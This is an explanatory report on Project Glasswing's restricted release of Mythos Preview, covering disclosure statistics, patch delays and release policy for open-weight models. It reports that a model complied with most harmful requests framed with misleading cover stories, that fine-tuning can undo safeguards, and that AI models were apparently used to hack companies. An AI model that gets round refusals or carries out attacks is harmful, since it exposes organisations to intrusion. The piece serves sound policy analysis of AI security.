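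The most detailed evidence on how defenders used their time is a study by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London. He compared 13 member firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, using the public CVE list, which gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier and a date and names the companies affected. The 13 are the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic's rules excluded Chinese-controlled companies from the programme throughout.

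The two groups are very different. Before the launch, the average member disclosed 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one. Mosk therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed:

log(1 + *Nᵢₜ*) = *αᵢ* + *δₜ* + *β* · *Accessᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*.

*Nᵢₜ* is the number of flaws that firm *i* disclosed in month *t*. The term *αᵢ* accounts for permanent differences between firms, *δₜ* accounts for changes that affected all firms in that month, and *εᵢₜ* is random variation. *Accessᵢₜ* is 1 once a member has the model and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth that came with access.

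Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.2, members' disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or by 36 flaws per member per month. His standard error of 0.206 implies a 95% confidence interval for this increase of about 46% to 228%. Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose, about two and a half times.

The main problem is that Anthropic chose large American companies with extensive software and big security teams, which might have been about to find more flaws anyway. Mosk has reasonable replies. The two groups didn't diverge significantly in the months before access, and he finds no effect when he pretends the launch happened a year earlier. When he allows for the members having their own upward trend, the increase is still about 100%. But these checks can't rule out some other change that affected large American companies in the spring and summer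 of 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, in June. The Chinese firms couldn't use any of the American models, so by the summer the comparison mixed the effect of belonging to Glasswing with the effect of being able to buy American AI at all.

Companies that could buy everything except Mythos Preview are a better comparison for judging the head start. Members' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of 26 large non-Chinese firms, with a confidence interval from a 5% fall to a 107% rise. This is much weaker evidence, although a test that Mosk used to allow for the small number of members found the increase statistically significant.

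The 40% covers only two months of access, so it shouldn't be treated as a corrected version of the 120%. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in June. In those two months, the members' increase relative to the Chinese firms was also fairly small, at 27% and then 68%, measured from February. The larger gains came from June onwards, when Mosk no longer had a clean American comparison group.

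Members' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm per month to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But these finds made up only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although Anthropic hadn't given independent researchers the model. Some of these reports may have come from members searching one another's software, but others presumably came from people using public models.

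Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a similar jump at 21 notable organisations, where disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The analysis had no comparison group, so it supports the timing of the increase but provides little evidence about the cause.

### Disclosed flaws are not patched systems

A company usually publishes a CVE record together with a fix, but the fix protects only the users who install it, and Mosk's data don't show which users did.

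Many flaws hadn't got that far. Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by the work of verifying, disclosing and patching them. The 13 members made about 470 additional disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take nearly two years, although the other partners were also publishing.

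Open-source projects seemed further behind. According to the security project Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list on such flaws, Anthropic's public tally on 22 May showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 known patches, or 6%. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found this strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Outsiders couldn't check how serious the flaws were. But the low patching rate meant less than it seemed to, because the programme was six weeks old and researchers commonly allow 90 days for a repair before they publish a flaw.

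Repairs are slow even at large companies. Mosk examined flaws that researchers had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes such reports to software makers. Before members had Mythos Preview, they typically took about 109 days to repair a flaw (converted from Mosk's logarithmic average) and repaired 28% within 90 days. They didn't become noticeably slower afterwards, despite the many new finds. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

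That is encouraging, but 109 days is most of the time between the launch and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. At that speed, a member would have repaired a flaw reported on launch day in late July, a month before the weights came out. An organisation that joined on 2 June would have repaired the first flaws it found in mid-September, more than three weeks after the weights came out. These dates are only a rough guide, because companies may repair flaws they find themselves faster than those reported by outsiders.

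Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, typically passed on a repair within a day of its publication. Organisations then have to install it, which can take longer. The attackers who used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek found many organisations that hadn't installed older repairs.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 could sometimes write an exploit from this information alone. If defenders find and patch more flaws, attackers could therefore have more flaws to exploit wherever users are slow to update.

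So far, attackers don't seem to have made much use of it. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of members' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because members disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of members' flaws that were exploited did not change relative to the 26 large firms.

Mosk cautions that his counts could miss a moderate rise or fall, and that attackers had probably prepared many of the summer's attacks before April. Most of his data on exploitation concern flaws published before anyone could download GLM-5.3. It is therefore too early to know whether the repairs hold up against attackers with a comparable model, which is what the head start was meant to achieve.

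### Who benefits outside the programme

Everyone who uses members' software benefits when they repair it, and a large part of the world uses Windows, iPhones or Chrome. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But better-tested software from Microsoft doesn't fix a small company's weak passwords or the faulty login check on its website. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need advanced tools, but by June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview.

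Outside researchers may have spread a little of the benefit to other companies. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than before, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Mosk interprets this as researchers moving away from software that the model had already searched. But the increase amounts to fewer than 30 additional flaws a month for all 981 researchers who had done most of their work on members' code. Part of the decline in their reports on members' code may also continue a trend that began before April.

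ProMarket objects on antitrust grounds that members share technical information privately and can secure their products before competitors can. Anthropic expanded the group in June but still decided who could join. The divide between countries is sharper, since Chinese and Russian companies could not join at all.

In Lawfare, an American national security publication, supporters of a broader effort to help defenders compare restricted access to a quarantine that allows time to develop and distribute vaccines. They want governments and companies to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into usable tools, and distribute those tools widely. This approach seems right, because most small organisations have nobody who could do much with access to Mythos Preview alone.

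On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. One week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. The American government then forced Anthropic to suspend it. When Fable returned about two weeks later, it had another safeguard that Anthropic said would reject some harmless requests, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic opened its expanded verification programme, which includes Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for six weeks.

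### When restrictions burden defenders more than attackers

Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* calls all attempts to control access futile. He argues that attackers can run open-weight models without anyone's permission, while defenders who depend on American services have their requests blocked. His main example is Hugging Face, which had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach. Stamos had called Glasswing "really necessary" in April, but by August he was complaining that White House restrictions were making models harder to use for defence.

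Stamos's two statements are compatible, because the value of a restriction depends on what else an attacker can get. An attacker who can't use a closed model will use the best open-weight one, so the restriction deprives the attacker only of the difference in ability between the two. As that difference shrinks, the restriction does less to stop attacks, but defenders still have to deal with refusals and apply for access.

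On CyberBench, the difference has already vanished for making crash files. Anthropic's safeguards apparently kept ordinary users of Opus 5.5 from making them, but anyone could get them cheaply from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. "Futile" is a fair description of that restriction. The word is much less convincing for GPT-6 Astra, because no open-weight model has shown that it can break into anything like Zero Energy.

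It would make sense to relax the restrictions on each kind of work as open-weight models become good at it. OpenAI already does something similar by giving a permissive version of GPT-6 Sol to more customers than it gives a permissive version of Astra.

Another of Schneier's reasons to doubt how much restriction achieved was that the security company Aisle had reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with older, cheaper public models (*On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, 2026). Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, so this doesn't prove that Aisle would have found the same flaws first. Schneier also argued that it is easier for an AI model to find a flaw for somebody to repair than to find one and turn it into an attack. This gives defenders an advantage, but he expects it to shrink.

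Another Lawfare article offers some support for the distinction. It describes open-weight models as already very useful for coordinating attacks, but in an evaluation it cites, Kimi 2.5, released in January, was weaker than the leading closed models at discovering and exploiting flaws. Restricting exploit writing while leaving code review open would therefore probably hinder defenders least. It would still hinder them somewhat, because they often need a working exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious.

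Open-weight models have advantages for defenders outside the access programmes. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost participants $25 per million input tokens, about 14 times what DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro in the spring. Users of open-weight models also don't need anyone's approval, and no government or developer can switch off their copy during an investigation. The suspension of Fable showed that users of closed models do face this risk.

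The same permanence makes the risk of misuse irreversible, as AISI warns. The danger from any one model should still decline as users fix the flaws it can find, although badly maintained systems may stay exposed for years. Delaying publication by a few months could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, even if the weights eventually become public.

### What developers of open-weight models could do

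The simplest option is a staged release, in which the developer gives selected defenders access to the model through its own service before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but its planned delay was only two weeks, and Glasswing members typically took 109 days to repair a reported flaw. A delay of four months would be far more useful. But if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime, the one that waited loses customers and defenders gain little. Long delays would probably require an agreement among the leading developers.

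Another option is to filter the training data so that the model never learns about attacks. This is most promising when a dangerous ability depends on specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few texts. Much of hacking doesn't, because a model that can repair a program can often also find ways to break it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill in coding and reasoning, and according to Mosk, the company didn't train the model to hack.

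Filtering might remove some specialised techniques, such as those for taking over a browser. But a filter strict enough to remove general hacking ability would also make the model bad at programming. Users could restore some of what was removed by giving the agent documents about attacks or by training it further, as Z.ai did to improve GLM-5.3's exploit writing.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when they came with a misleading cover story, according to Realtid. Better training might lower that figure, but a security tester and an intruder often need the same commands, and a downloaded model cannot check which one is asking.

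AISI thinks that several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. Filtering and refusal training would stop people who lack the skill or computing power to retrain a model. They offer less protection against capable attackers, who could undo much of both with further training and then share the altered weights. Delaying the release of the weights avoids this problem, because nobody can retrain them until the developer publishes them.
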